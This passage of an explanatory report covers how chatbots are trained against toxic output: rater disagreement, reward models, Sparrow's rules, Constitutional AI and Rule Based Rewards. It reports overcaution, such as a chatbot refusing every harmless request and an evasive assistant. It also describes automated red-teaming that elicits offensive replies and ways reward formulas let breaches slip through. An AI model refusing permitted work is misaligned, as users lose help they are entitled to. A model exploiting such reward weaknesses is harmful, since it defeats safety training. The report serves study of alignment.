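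Of the human attackers' questions, 36% were offensive themselves, compared with 2.3% of those from the machine's simple list. The machine was therefore better at finding polite questions that lead to offensive replies, which are the ones an ordinary user is likely to ask. However, the method relies on the classifier to detect offensive replies, so researchers never see the insults it misses. Perez and colleagues recommend using the method alongside human testing.

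For DeepMind's Sparrow, Glaese and colleagues used the template "List of ___ questions to ask ___", filling the first gap with words like "medical", "legal" and "sexual" and the second with "someone" or "an AI". The resulting questions opened practice conversations during training, in which reward models rather than human raters scored Sparrow's answers.

Kim and colleagues report that by 2026 researchers were increasingly using automated probing because it is cheap and easy to scale. They also cite evidence that people are better than automated methods at finding stereotypes that depend on context or culture. One of their participants, a private tutor, had heard that parents in one area wanted tutors only from prestigious universities. The tutor asked a chatbot to imagine a parent who interviews a graduate of a regional university and then disparages the graduate to a friend on the phone.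 A model continuing a generic list of questions would be unlikely to invent that scene. Developers such as Anthropic still pay people to probe chatbots.

### Who the raters were and how often they disagreed

Everyone who rated Sparrow lived in the United Kingdom, spoke English as a first language and had at least an undergraduate degree. About 81% were white, and 61% were between 25 and 44. Before they began, they worked through five to ten practice examples with explained answers. For comparing replies and judging finished conversations, the researchers kept data only from people who passed at least 75% of the comprehension checks.

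Even this fairly uniform and trained group often disagreed. When raters chose the best of three replies, they agreed 67% of the time, excluding ties, compared with about 33% for random picking. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.44. Glaese and colleagues point out that earlier projects had trained better models on judgements with similarly low agreement. That is plausible, since random mistakes tend to cancel out over tens of thousands of comparisons, although a bias shared by most of the raters would not.

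To see how judgements vary across a more diverse group, researchers need many people to rate the same conversations, but most datasets have three to five raters per conversation. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, recruited 123 Americans spread across ethnic and age groups, who each rated the same 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. Removing 19 careless raters left 104 judgements of each conversation. About 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

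Group membership explains only some of the disagreement. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports low agreement on the DICES conversations (an alpha of 0.24), but found that raters' demographics were of little use in predicting their answers. Demographics, especially age, predicted ratings much better in a larger toxicity dataset with similarly low agreement.

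In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate replies to questions related to gender. Men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women did, while age, politics and ethnicity made no significant difference to the toxicity ratings. People of the same gender also disagreed with each other, with an alpha of 0.38 among both women and men, so a developer who hired one man and one woman to rate each reply would still miss most of the variety in people's views.

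Using experts doesn't remove the disagreement. One of Google's in-house safety experts also rated the DICES conversations, and five others checked the ratings. The expert rating differed from the majority of ordinary raters in 34% of cases, nearly always because the expert found the conversation unsafe and the majority did not. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026), board-certified psychiatrists could not reliably agree on whether AI replies were therapeutically appropriate, because they worked from different professional frameworks. Language models used as judges disagree less than people, but *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) still found that any two of them gave conflicting safety labels to 10% to 20% of samples.

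### One verdict or many

When several people rate a reply, a developer can keep all their ratings or only the majority verdict. Using the majority makes the most sense when raters make careless mistakes. If each rater independently misjudges a clear case 20% of the time, a majority of three is wrong only about 10% of the time. Majority verdicts suit a rule such as the ban on claiming to have a body, where there is usually a right answer and a dissenting rater has probably misread something.

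The same majority vote works badly when the dissenting rater has noticed a real problem. If a tenth of the raters belong to the group that a joke is about, they will form a majority on a random panel of three less than 3% of the time. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which members of the targeted group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did, so panels with more of those members would probably have reached some different verdicts. Majority voting also hides how many raters disagreed. If a third of them call a reply unsafe, the training data will record it as safe, just as if nobody had objected.

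One alternative is to count a single objection as a violation, as Glaese and colleagues did in an experiment with two raters per conversation. This protects minorities, but it also counts every mistaken objection as a violation. With the same 20% error rate, two raters would wrongly flag 36% of harmless conversations.

Ali and colleagues trained seven language models on the same toxicity ratings, processed in different ways. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on their measure, and taking a majority vote reduced it by 0.158. Using only replies on which all raters agreed reduced it by only 0.039, but few replies met that condition, so those models had little to learn from. The amount of data also differed between the other versions. GPT-4o-mini, a language model, scored the results.

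Averaging the ratings did almost as well as keeping them all, with a reduction of 0.229, even though it left only one label for each reply. This suggests that much of the benefit came from recording how toxic people found a reply, and less from preserving each person's opinion. Five-point ratings also worked better than yes-or-no ones in the same experiment. Sparrow's researchers collected five-point ratings but reduced them to two categories, so they may have lost useful information.

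Researchers still disagree about what dissent among raters means. Aroyo and colleagues, who built DICES to preserve that dissent, acknowledge that they cannot yet reliably separate sincere differences of opinion from mistakes and badly designed questions. A chatbot also has to send one reply, even when raters disagree. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) compares this to a court, which issues a binding ruling by majority but publishes the dissenting opinions. A developer following this model would store each rater's verdict even if the first chatbot trains only on the majority's. If one group later turns out to have consistently objected to a certain kind of joke, the developer can retrain on the old ratings instead of collecting new ones.

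## Building reward models from human judgements

To train Sparrow, DeepMind asked raters to choose between replies and to judge whether conversations broke a rule. Glaese and colleagues trained a preference model on the choices and a rule model on the judgements, starting both from copies of Chinchilla, Sparrow's underlying language model. They then combined the models' scores into one number, using a formula that can allow a serious rule violation if people would otherwise like the reply.

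### Turning choices into scores

The preference model uses a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by comparing them in pairs. The formula gives each reply a positive number, called its strength, and assumes that a rater's chance of choosing a reply equals its share of the pair's combined strength. A rater would then choose a reply of strength 3 over a reply of strength 1 three times out of four.

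A reward model's score r can be negative, so the formula uses e^r as the strength, which is always positive. For two replies, A and B, this gives:

P(B chosen) = e^(r_B) ÷ (e^(r_B) + e^(r_A)) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_B − r_A))

The first version is a softmax, which turns any list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With four replies, the sum in the denominator has four terms. The second version shows that the probability depends only on the gap between the two scores.

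In the earlier example about the untidy flatmate, the polite reply B scored 1.5 and the insulting reply A scored −0.5. Their strengths are about 4.48 and 0.61, so the predicted chance that a rater picks B is 4.48 ÷ 5.09, or 88%.

The model learns these scores from the raters' choices rather than being given them. After each comparison, the model is adjusted to make the rater's choice more probable. The penalty for each comparison is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If the rater picks B, the penalty is 0.13 and the scores hardly move, but if the rater picks A, the penalty is 2.13 and the push on the scores is about seven times as strong.

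When raters disagree, their judgements push the scores in opposite directions and partly cancel out. If 70 out of 100 people choose B, the total penalty is lowest when the model predicts 70%, which needs a gap of only 0.85 between the scores. The gap therefore measures how consistently people prefer one reply rather than how much better they think it is. Two replies that differ slightly in wording can produce a bigger gap, if everyone prefers the smoother one, than a harmless reply and a vicious joke that only some raters recognise as vicious.

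*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the same Bradley-Terry formula by treating each reply's score as uncertain and the preferred reply as the one whose score happens to come out higher. The derivation holds under certain assumptions about that uncertainty. It treats disagreement as random variation around one shared scale of quality, which describes careless mistakes better than two groups of people with different standards.

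For Sparrow, Glaese and colleagues also split each choice among several replies into pairs of the preferred reply and one of the others, then added a random reply from an unrelated conversation to each pair. This taught the model to give low scores to off-topic replies. They also trained it to predict whether raters had found an answer plausible and supported by its quoted evidence.

### Two bad replies

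The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would leave them unchanged. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLBFF* that a score such as −14.5 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other replies to the same prompt. So the formula alone can't show that two insulting replies are both unacceptable.

To handle cases where raters marked every reply as bad, Glaese and colleagues added an imaginary reply with a fixed score of 0 and trained the reward model as if raters had chosen it. If the model scores two insults at 0 each, it predicts a one-in-three chance that the rater rejects both. Lowering both scores to −2 raises the predicted chance to 79%, so when raters do reject both, training lowers both scores. A further penalty keeps scores centred around zero, which makes 0 a usable dividing line.

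Meta collected a separate label for the same purpose when it trained the chat version of Llama 2. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report in *Llama 2* that annotators comparing replies for safety also recorded whether each reply was safe. Both replies were unsafe in 35% of the comparisons and safe in 47%. Only 18% paired a safe reply with an unsafe one, so more than four-fifths of the choices gave no direct information about the line between safe and unsafe.

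In practice, preference scores may still indicate how good a single reply is. Touvron and colleagues had three annotators grade answers on a seven-point scale, and found that their reward models' scores agreed well with the grades overall, even though they trained the models only on pairs of answers. The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't guarantee this agreement, so a developer who wants to use a fixed cut-off has to check for it.

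Touvron and colleagues also changed the formula to account for how strongly annotators preferred one reply over the other. Annotators rated their chosen reply as significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better, and training subtracted a margin from the score gap, using larger margins for stronger preferences. With a margin of 1, for example, a gap of 2 counts as a gap of 1, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. This made the helpfulness model more accurate, especially on pairs with a clear difference.

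### The rule model

The rule model takes as input a conversation followed by a yes/no question about whether Sparrow followed a particular rule, with the rule written out in full. Chinchilla already assigns a probability to every possible next word, so the researchers trained it to give a high probability to "Yes" or "No", whichever matched the rater's verdict. The probability of "Yes" is the score. For a conversation containing the remark about the filthy pig, the score might be 0.05 for the rule against insults and 0.99 for the rule against medical advice.

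Because the rule is part of the question, one model can cover all 23 rules. Learning about hostile language from the rule on threats can help the model with the rule on insults, which had only a few dozen violations in the training data. This format also saves computation, because the conversation comes first in the input and the rule comes near the end, so the computer processes the conversation once and reuses the result for each rule.

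A rule score rates a single conversation without comparing replies, so it is better suited than a preference score to deciding whether a reply is acceptable. However, the score is a probability that depends on the training data. Most of that data came from raters who were trying to make Sparrow break a rule, so violations are far more common in it than in ordinary use. The rule model may therefore overestimate the probability of a violation in ordinary users' conversations, as with the Perspective scores that Hartmann and colleagues criticised.

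### Comparing it with a single harm classifier

Earlier developers had usually trained one classifier to separate safe from unsafe text. Glaese and colleagues compared that approach with their rule model on the 538 conversations in which raters had attacked a specific rule. They trained both models on 70% of the conversations, then tested whether the models could tell if any rule had been broken in the remaining 161 or so. The general classifier learned from a single safe-or-unsafe label for each conversation. The rule model learned from the verdict on each rule, and at test time the researchers used its highest violation probability across all the rules.

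They measured the results by AUC, the area under a curve that plots a classifier's correct detections against its false alarms. The AUC is the chance that the classifier gives a higher violation score to a randomly chosen conversation that broke a rule than to a randomly chosen one that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1.

| Training data | Rule model | General harm classifier |
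|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Half of it | 0.81 | 0.69 |

With all the data, the rule model put 15% of such pairs in the wrong order, compared with 23% for the general classifier. Even with half the data, it did better than the general classifier with all of it. A developer could therefore collect less data and expose raters to less abuse.

With only about 161 test conversations, chance could easily move each figure by a few hundredths. The two models also differed in design as well as labels. The rule model answered a question in words, so it could use what Chinchilla had already learned about insults or financial advice, while the general classifier was a new output layer that had to learn the meaning of "unsafe" from a few hundred examples. Some of the improvement may therefore come from framing the task as a question rather than from using specific rules.

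Newer work at NVIDIA also supports asking about one standard at a time. Wang and colleagues trained reward models to predict whether a reply meets a stated principle, such as clarity or accuracy, and found that these could outperform Bradley-Terry models trained on matched data. They used a language model to extract the principles from written comments by more than 7,000 annotators. They kept a principle only if every other annotator of the same reply had raised a similar one, which cut 1.2 million principles to about 100,000. That filter makes sense for clarity, but for toxicity it would share the weakness of majority voting, because it discards concerns that only some annotators raise.

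### Combining the scores

Sparrow uses the two kinds of score in two places, with a different formula in each. The first is reranking, which means sampling several replies and showing the user the one with the highest score. For each turn Sparrow samples eight replies, four of them based on web searches, and scores each one as follows:

reranking score = [e^R ÷ (e^R + e^M)] × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

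R is the reply's preference score and M is the average preference score on a set of test comparisons. The term in square brackets is the Bradley-Terry formula again, and gives the chance that a rater would choose this reply over an average one. Each p is the rule model's probability that Sparrow followed one of the n rules. Multiplying them and taking the nth root gives their geometric mean, a kind of average that is zero if any of the probabilities is zero.

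The second place is reinforcement learning, where the reward for a reply is:

reward = normalised preference score + mean of the normalised rule scores − length penalty − format penalty

Normalising a score means subtracting its recent average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies. Without this step, the preference scores, which can be any number, could outweigh the rule scores, which lie between 0 and 1. The length penalty deducts a tiny amount for each token to encourage short answers. The format penalty deducts a large amount if a reply doesn't follow the expected layout of a conversation.

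### How averaging hides a serious breach

Both formulas average over the rules, so each rule counts for less as the list grows. To see the effect on reranking, suppose that in the flatmate example reply A is now lively and full of useful advice but calls the flatmate a pig, while reply B is polite but dull. A has a preference score of 1.0, B has 0.2, and the average is 0, so the chance of beating an average reply is 0.73 for A and 0.55 for B. The rule model gives A only a 0.40 probability of having followed the rule against insults, and every other rule score for both replies is 0.95.

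With two rules, the geometric mean for A is √(0.40 × 0.95), or 0.62, and its final score is 0.73 × 0.62 = 0.45. B scores 0.55 × 0.95 = 0.52 and wins. Adding more rules that both replies follow equally well changes the result:

| Number of rules | Reply A (insulting) | Reply B (polite) | Shown to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.52 | B |
| 3 | 0.521 | 0.522 | B |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.52 | A |
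| 23 | 0.67 | 0.52 | A |

Both replies are the same in the first row and the last. With 23 rules, the 22 irrelevant ones raise A's average to 0.91, and A wins because its preference score is higher. Even if the rule model gave a 99% probability that A's insult broke the rule, A would still win by 0.57 to 0.52. B would win only if A's score on that rule fell below about 0.0014.

The training reward has the same weakness. If one rule score falls five standard deviations below its usual level, a very clear warning, the mean over 23 rules drops by only about 0.22. A preference score that is a quarter of a standard deviation higher outweighs that drop.

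Sparrow's preference model could plausibly score a toxic reply highly enough to outweigh the rules it breaks. Glaese and colleagues report that the model gives high scores to factual answers with clear supporting evidence, and that Sparrow sometimes found web pages supporting stereotyped opinions. A stereotype backed by a quotation could therefore earn a high preference score while breaking only one or two rules. The researchers attribute Sparrow's remaining weakness on stereotypes partly to such search results and partly to the shortage of training data. Dilution may also have contributed to this weakness.

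The AUC comparison doesn't resolve this concern, because the researchers used the highest violation probability across the rules, not the average. A developer could do the same when choosing replies by replacing the geometric mean with the lowest rule score. A would then score 0.73 × 0.40 = 0.29 and rank below B regardless of the number of rules. But a false alarm on any one rule would then count in full instead of being averaged with the other rule scores. If the rule model wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies on each of 23 rules, and its mistakes are independent, 37% of harmless replies will get at least one wrong flag.

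Multiplying the rule scores without taking the nth root would also let B win, but small differences would add up. A reply that scores 0.93 on every rule would have a product almost 40% lower than one that scores 0.95 on every rule, although no reader would notice the difference.

### Selecting the rules that matter

Another remedy is to score each pair of replies only on the rules that separate them. In *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) first had the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 language model score both replies on 100 safety rules. They then selected the five rules with the largest difference in score, giving some extra weight to rules relevant to the user's message. They trained a smaller model to predict these five, so that later pairs needed only ten scores instead of 200.

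Irrelevant rules also caused problems during scoring. When the researchers asked whether a reply about cybercrime followed a rule on protecting animals, and allowed only "yes" or "no", the probabilities of the two answers fluctuated. They added "irrelevant" as a third answer and used the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no" as the score, which keeps the score close to zero when a rule doesn't apply.

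Using only the rules with the largest differences helps when many trivial differences would otherwise outweigh a serious one. Suppose the insulting reply scores 0.55 lower than the polite one on the insult rule but 0.03 higher on each of 22 other rules. The insulting reply scores slightly higher when averaged over all 23 rules, but the polite reply scores clearly higher when averaged over the five rules with the largest differences.

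Li and colleagues averaged the five scores, labelled the reply with the higher average as better, and trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on about 1,000 pairs labelled this way. They tested it on the safety part of RewardBench, a public test of how often a reward model scores the better of two replies higher. The table gives the percentage correct for different ways of labelling the training pairs.

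| Labelling method | All 740 pairs | Questions a model should refuse (136) | Requests for offensive text (100) | Harmless requests with alarming words (250) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five selected rules | 95.1 | 91.2 | 99.0 | 93.2 |
| All 100 rules, averaged | 93.9 | 81.6 | 100.0 | 95.6 |
| Five random rules for each pair | 93.3 | 79.9 | 99.3 | 95.4 |
| GPT-4's direct choice, without rules | 93.4 | 79.4 | 99.0 | 96.0 |

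Overall, the model beat averaging all the rules by about nine pairs out of 740. It gained about 13 pairs among the questions it should refuse and lost six among the harmless requests, so part of the improvement may come from a general tendency to refuse. For offensive text, the category closest to toxic output, every method scored 99% or more, which left almost no room to show an improvement.

The evidence for using five rules also looks weak. In a separate experiment with two training runs per setting, five rules scored 94.9%, while three, ten and all 100 rules each scored 93.9%. If adding rules really diluted their effect, the score should decline more steadily as rules are added. The researchers also chose their settings using scores from the same benchmark on which they reported the final result, which probably inflated that result.

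One of Li and colleagues' examples shows a different problem. A user asks the chatbot to talk like Chandler, the sarcastic character from the television series *Friends*. One reply is cheerful, and the other complains about yet another person wanting to talk. The replies differ most on three rules, which are against being rude, against judgemental language and in favour of a polite tone, so the method prefers the cheerful reply. Li and colleagues consider this sensible, but the user had asked for sarcasm. The three rules are also nearly identical, so a single difference in tone counts three times. The mathematical argument for selecting the rules with the largest differences assumes that each rule provides independent evidence, which these three clearly don't.

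Selecting a subset of the rules would not fix Sparrow's reranking formula by itself either. With five rules instead of 23, the insulting reply in the flatmate example still scores higher, 0.58 to 0.52, because its preference score carries the same weight as before. To prevent this, a developer has to keep a high preference score from making up for a broken rule.

### Keeping safety apart from helpfulness

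For Meta's Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, because a single model would have to learn two standards that sometimes conflict. Detailed instructions for making a bomb, for instance, may be very helpful but are unsafe. When training the chatbot, they used the safety score as the reward if the prompt was tagged as risky or the safety score fell below 0.15. Otherwise, they used the helpfulness score.

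A dangerous reply therefore couldn't make up for its lost reward by being useful, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe replies in Meta's test data. Of the replies that scored below 0.15, 89% were unsafe. The 45% of unsafe replies that it missed would have been scored purely on helpfulness if their prompts had no tag. A reply as doubtful as A, which scored 0.40 on the insult rule, might well pass such a threshold, although scores from different models are not directly comparable.

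The evidence for having two models is also mixed. On Meta's safety comparisons, the safety model agreed with annotators 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8%. The gap was wider where annotators thought one reply was significantly better (94.3% against 89.9%). On helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model had a bigger lead, at 63.2% against 56.2%. Each model did best on its own subject, but these figures don't measure how one combined model would have performed.

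*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) trained a model to reason before it answers, and compared separate rewards for safety and helpfulness with a single preference reward used for every prompt. The separate rewards gave a better balance between resisting harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The safety reward came from a moderation service that scores text for categories such as harassment, hate and violence.

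Later developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have also separated the two signals. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes training a helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of replies and a safety model on replies to 106,000 prompts, with each reply labelled safe or unsafe. Since the safety model judges one reply at a time, it avoids the problem of choosing between two insults. It also assesses the chatbot's reasoning as well as the final answer, while the helpfulness model assesses only the answer.

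DeepSeek scores each reply for either helpfulness or safety, depending on which set the training prompt belongs to, instead of averaging the two scores. This prevents one score from diluting the other, but it makes how the prompts are sorted very important. A question about an untidy flatmate would probably belong to the helpfulness set, where no safety model would check the reply for insults. In the safety set, a curt refusal could score as well as a thoughtful answer.

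In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team used a safety classifier as the reward for training a small chatbot. The team warned that rewarding safety alone could lead to blanket refusals. To try to prevent this, it used a hybrid reward that added a score from a separate helpfulness model and also aimed for a low refusal rate.

Some safety work still uses comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a safety model based on Llama 3 that learned from pairs of replies in which expert annotators had marked the safety violations. Safe RLHF also learns from pairs, but it maximises helpfulness while keeping the average harm score below a limit (*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, 2026).

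*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) uses a stricter rule for combining the scores. One model scores a reply's helpfulness and another its safety, and a safety score of zero makes the whole reward zero. A safe but useless reply also earns little. The helpfulness score can be high even when the chatbot withholds what the user asked for, if it offers a useful and safe alternative. If a user wants a vile message to send to a flatmate, a firm but civil draft could therefore earn more than either the insult or a bare refusal. The rule fails if the safety model doesn't detect the insult, because a toxic reply wrongly scored as safe can still earn the full reward for being helpful.

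## Letting a language model apply the written rules

Developers used raters' verdicts to train Sparrow's rule model to recognise insults. A large language model can already recognise insults to some extent because of its training text, so developers can show it a reply and a written rule, ask whether the reply follows the rule, and train the chatbot on the answer. Researchers call such judgements AI feedback. Anthropic used AI feedback against harmful output in 2022, and OpenAI published three further methods in 2024 and 2025.

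### Why developers wanted fewer human labels

Human labels are expensive, and they go out of date. If a developer decides that its chatbot may now translate hateful comments for moderators, someone has to find and replace every old label that rewarded a refusal to translate. When a language model does the grading, the developer can instead edit the model's instructions and run it again.

Raters also fill gaps in vague instructions with their own views, as OpenAI's raters did by favouring replies with a US suicide hotline number. *Constitutional AI* describes a similar problem with Anthropic's first assistant. Crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful messages. The assistant then often refused to discuss controversial questions, and after one objectionable message it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation.

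Detailed instructions can leave gaps too. Mu and colleagues at OpenAI asked annotators with months of experience labelling similar prompts to collect varied replies to each prompt. The researchers didn't specify how many of the harmless prompts should include a refusal marked as a bad reply, and only a third did. The reward model trained on this data scored refusals of harmless requests almost as highly as helpful answers. The resulting chatbot refused every harmless request in the test set, even though the safety labels made up only 1% of the reward model's data.

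Mu's team discovered the fault only after reinforcement learning had finished. They fixed the data by adding bad examples drawn from a list of about 50 refusals, then retrained the model. They argue that AI feedback lets a developer correct this kind of mistake much faster.

### Critique, revision and comparison

Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, starts with a chatbot trained only to be helpful, which often complies with harmful requests. In the first stage, the chatbot corrects its own replies. In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the chatbot recommends an app. The researchers then instruct it to list the ways in which its reply is harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous or illegal. The chatbot writes a critique saying that getting into the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy. The researchers then tell it to rewrite the reply without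 the harmful content, and in the new version it advises the user against the idea.

The researchers repeated this four times for each prompt, each time drawing one of 16 written principles at random. They used 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, of which people wrote 42,496 and a language model wrote the rest. They then trained a fresh language model to imitate the revised replies, a step called supervised fine-tuning. To keep the model useful, they also trained it on helpful answers to 135,296 ordinary requests.

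Many of the critiques were inaccurate or exaggerated, yet the revisions were still generally less harmful than the original replies. With large models, asking for a revision without a critique worked almost as well. Using more principles didn't improve the harmlessness scores, although the researchers thought it made the replies more varied.

In the second stage, a language model replaces the human rater in choosing between replies. The fine-tuned chatbot writes two replies to a harmful prompt. A separate model, the grader, is given the conversation, both replies and a principle, and selects the reply that fits the principle better. One such principle favors the reply that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The researchers trained a preference model on 182,831 of these choices and 135,296 human choices about helpfulness. The rest of the process is ordinary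 RLHF.

The preference model also learns from the grader's confidence in its choice. If the grader gives A a probability of 70% and B 30%, the preference model learns to predict 70% for A, as it would if 70 out of 100 raters had chosen A. The researchers found that this worked much better than recording A as the outright winner.

The researchers also let the grader reason in writing before it answered. This made it better at identifying the less harmful reply, but it nearly always ended up close to certain, so they limited its probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a target of 99% requires a gap of 4.6 between the two replies' scores, while a target of 60% requires only 0.41. Without the limit, the chatbot learned to give more extreme responses.

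Crowdworkers then talked to pairs of models and chose the better reply at each turn, making 8,135 comparisons for harmlessness and 10,274 for helpfulness. They judged the models trained with AI feedback to be more harmless than one trained on human labels for both harmlessness and helpfulness, with little loss of helpfulness. The researchers also found that their models were almost never evasive and usually explained why they objected to a request.

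The comparison wasn't entirely fair to human feedback. The researchers told crowdworkers in this test to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, but the human labels used for training came from an earlier period, when crowdworkers had no such instruction. The model trained on those labels therefore lost points for evasiveness that its own raters had rewarded. The result shows that AI feedback can replace human labels for harm, but not that a language model judges harm better than people given the same instructions.

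Models trained for too long on AI feedback became harsh towards users or added stock phrases to most of their replies. Asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model correctly said no but then told the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." The researchers rewrote some of the principles to discourage accusatory replies, which seemed to help.

### Yes-or-no questions with fitted weights

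Mu and colleagues thought that principles like "choose the response that is less harmful" left too much to the grader. They wanted to control exactly which requests a chatbot refuses and how it words the refusal. Their method, Rule Based Rewards, breaks a behaviour policy into propositions, which are simple true-or-false statements about a reply, such as "contains a short apology", "expresses an inability to comply" and "criticises the user's request".

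A grader reads the conversation and one proposition, and can only answer yes or no. The probability it gives to "yes" is a feature, a number that describes the reply. Other features combine several propositions to estimate the probability that the reply belongs to a class such as "ideal" or "contains disallowed content". The method uses 20 features for requests that need a hard refusal, 23 for a soft refusal and 18 for requests the chatbot should answer.

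Each feature φ has a weight w, and the weighted features are added to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

Suppose someone asks for three more posts like the hateful comment on the football forum. The chatbot replies that it can't help with that, and adds that only a bigot would ask. It should have refused without insulting the user. The grader might give a probability of 0.98 that the reply refuses, 0.90 that it is judgemental and 0.02 that it complies.

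A simplified version of the rules has three classes. An ideal reply refuses without judging the user, a less good reply refuses but is judgemental, and an unacceptable reply complies. If a reply has a 0.98 probability of refusing and a 0.90 probability of being judgemental, its probability of being ideal is 0.98 × 0.10 = 0.098 and its probability of being less good is 0.98 × 0.90 = 0.882, which leaves 0.02 for unacceptable. With weights of 3, 1 and −3, the rules add 0.294 + 0.882 − 0.06 ≈ 1.12 to the reward. The table compares this reply with two others, and all the numbers are invented.

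| Reply | Ideal | Less good | Unacceptable | Score from rules | Helpfulness score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.82 | 0.5 | 3.32 |
| Judgemental refusal | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 1.12 | 0.6 | 1.72 |
| The three hateful posts | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.98 | −2.88 | 2.0 | −0.88 |

The helpfulness model alone would rank the hateful posts first and the polite refusal last. Adding the rules reverses the order, so the chatbot earns more reward for a judgemental refusal than for the posts, and the most for a polite refusal.

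The weights come from a fitting procedure. For each of about 6,700 prompts, a language model wrote four replies of known quality. For a request that needs a refusal, these were one perfect refusal, two flawed ones and one reply with the disallowed content. The procedure then adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty for each pair of replies:

penalty = max(0, 1 + total for the worse reply − total for the better reply)

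The penalty is zero once the better reply leads by at least one point. In the example, if all the weights start at zero, the polite refusal trails the judgemental one by 0.1, giving a penalty of 1.1, and trails the hateful posts by 1.5, giving a penalty of 2.5. With the weights in the table, every lead is larger than one, so all the penalties are zero. Because there are so few weights, fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

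The researchers labelled only 518 replies by hand and used them to reword the grader's instructions until its answers matched their own. The grader's accuracy depended heavily on its size. The smallest model averaged 44%, worse than tossing a coin. The next two averaged 68% and 75%, and the largest, which was comparable in size to GPT-4, averaged 94%.

### What changed from Sparrow

Sparrow also split good behaviour into separate rules and used a model to score each one. Glaese and colleagues trained that model on people's judgements of more than 14,000 conversations, whereas Mu's team used a general language model that follows written instructions. Mu's grader therefore applies an edited rule as soon as the developer changes the instructions. Sparrow's rule model could also take a new rule as input, but it had learned to apply rules from people's judgements on the old ones.

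Sparrow's reward averaged all the rules with equal weight, so 22 irrelevant rules could mask a serious breach of another. Fitted weights can instead make one proposition count far more than the rest, but the others can still outweigh it because the weighted scores are added together. In the example above, the hateful posts would score higher overall than the polite refusal if their helpfulness score rose above 6.2.

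Finally, Mu's rules depend on the request. They reward a refusal when the user asks for new hateful posts and penalize it when the user asks for a translation of an existing one. Sparrow's harm rules mostly described what a reply must not contain, so they gave little reason to prefer a helpful answer to an unnecessary refusal.

### Rule Based Rewards against human feedback

Mu and colleagues compared their method with a model trained on helpfulness alone and another also trained on human safety labels, using the repaired data. Members of the research team judged the replies without knowing which model had written them. They classified 283 prompts as ones the chatbot should answer and 70 as ones it should refuse.

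| Training | Replies without disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human feedback on safety | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score is a kind of average that falls sharply if either percentage is low:

F1 = 2 × safety × usefulness ÷ (safety + usefulness)

Rule Based Rewards had the highest F1, but human feedback gave the safest model. The difference in safety was clearer on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, marked 4.8% of replies from the Rule Based Rewards model as unsafe, compared with 1.2% from the human-feedback model. When measured with the researchers' own propositions, the figures were 4.0% and 0.2%.

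F1 treats a needless refusal as equally bad as a harmful reply, and many developers would disagree. Even the helpfulness-only model has a higher F1 than the human-feedback model, although 31% of its replies to the WildChat prompts counted as unsafe under the researchers' propositions. A developer making a chatbot for schools might reasonably choose the model with the lowest F1 in the table.

Developers can also combine the two kinds of feedback. In a smaller model, Mu's team added the rules to the reward model trained on human safety labels. Needless refusals, a fault that was easy to describe, fell by about 16 percentage points compared with human feedback alone.

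That division of labour would suit toxic output, because it is hard to write a clear yes-or-no question for judging whether a joke demeans someone. Mu and colleagues expect their method to be harder to apply to subjective tasks.

### Teaching the chatbot the text of the rules

In both Constitutional AI and Rule Based Rewards, only the grader receives the written rules during reinforcement learning. The chatbot learns them indirectly, from which replies earn a reward. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method for teaching the chatbot the text of the rules. The method applies to reasoning models, which write out their reasoning steps (a chain of thought) before they answer.

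OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained only for helpfulness. Suppose one training prompt asks for more posts like the one on the football forum. OpenAI places its policy on hateful content before the prompt, and the model writes a chain of thought that refers to the policy and then a refusal. A second model, which can also read the policy, filters out poor examples. OpenAI then removes the policy and keeps the prompt, the reasoning and the refusal.

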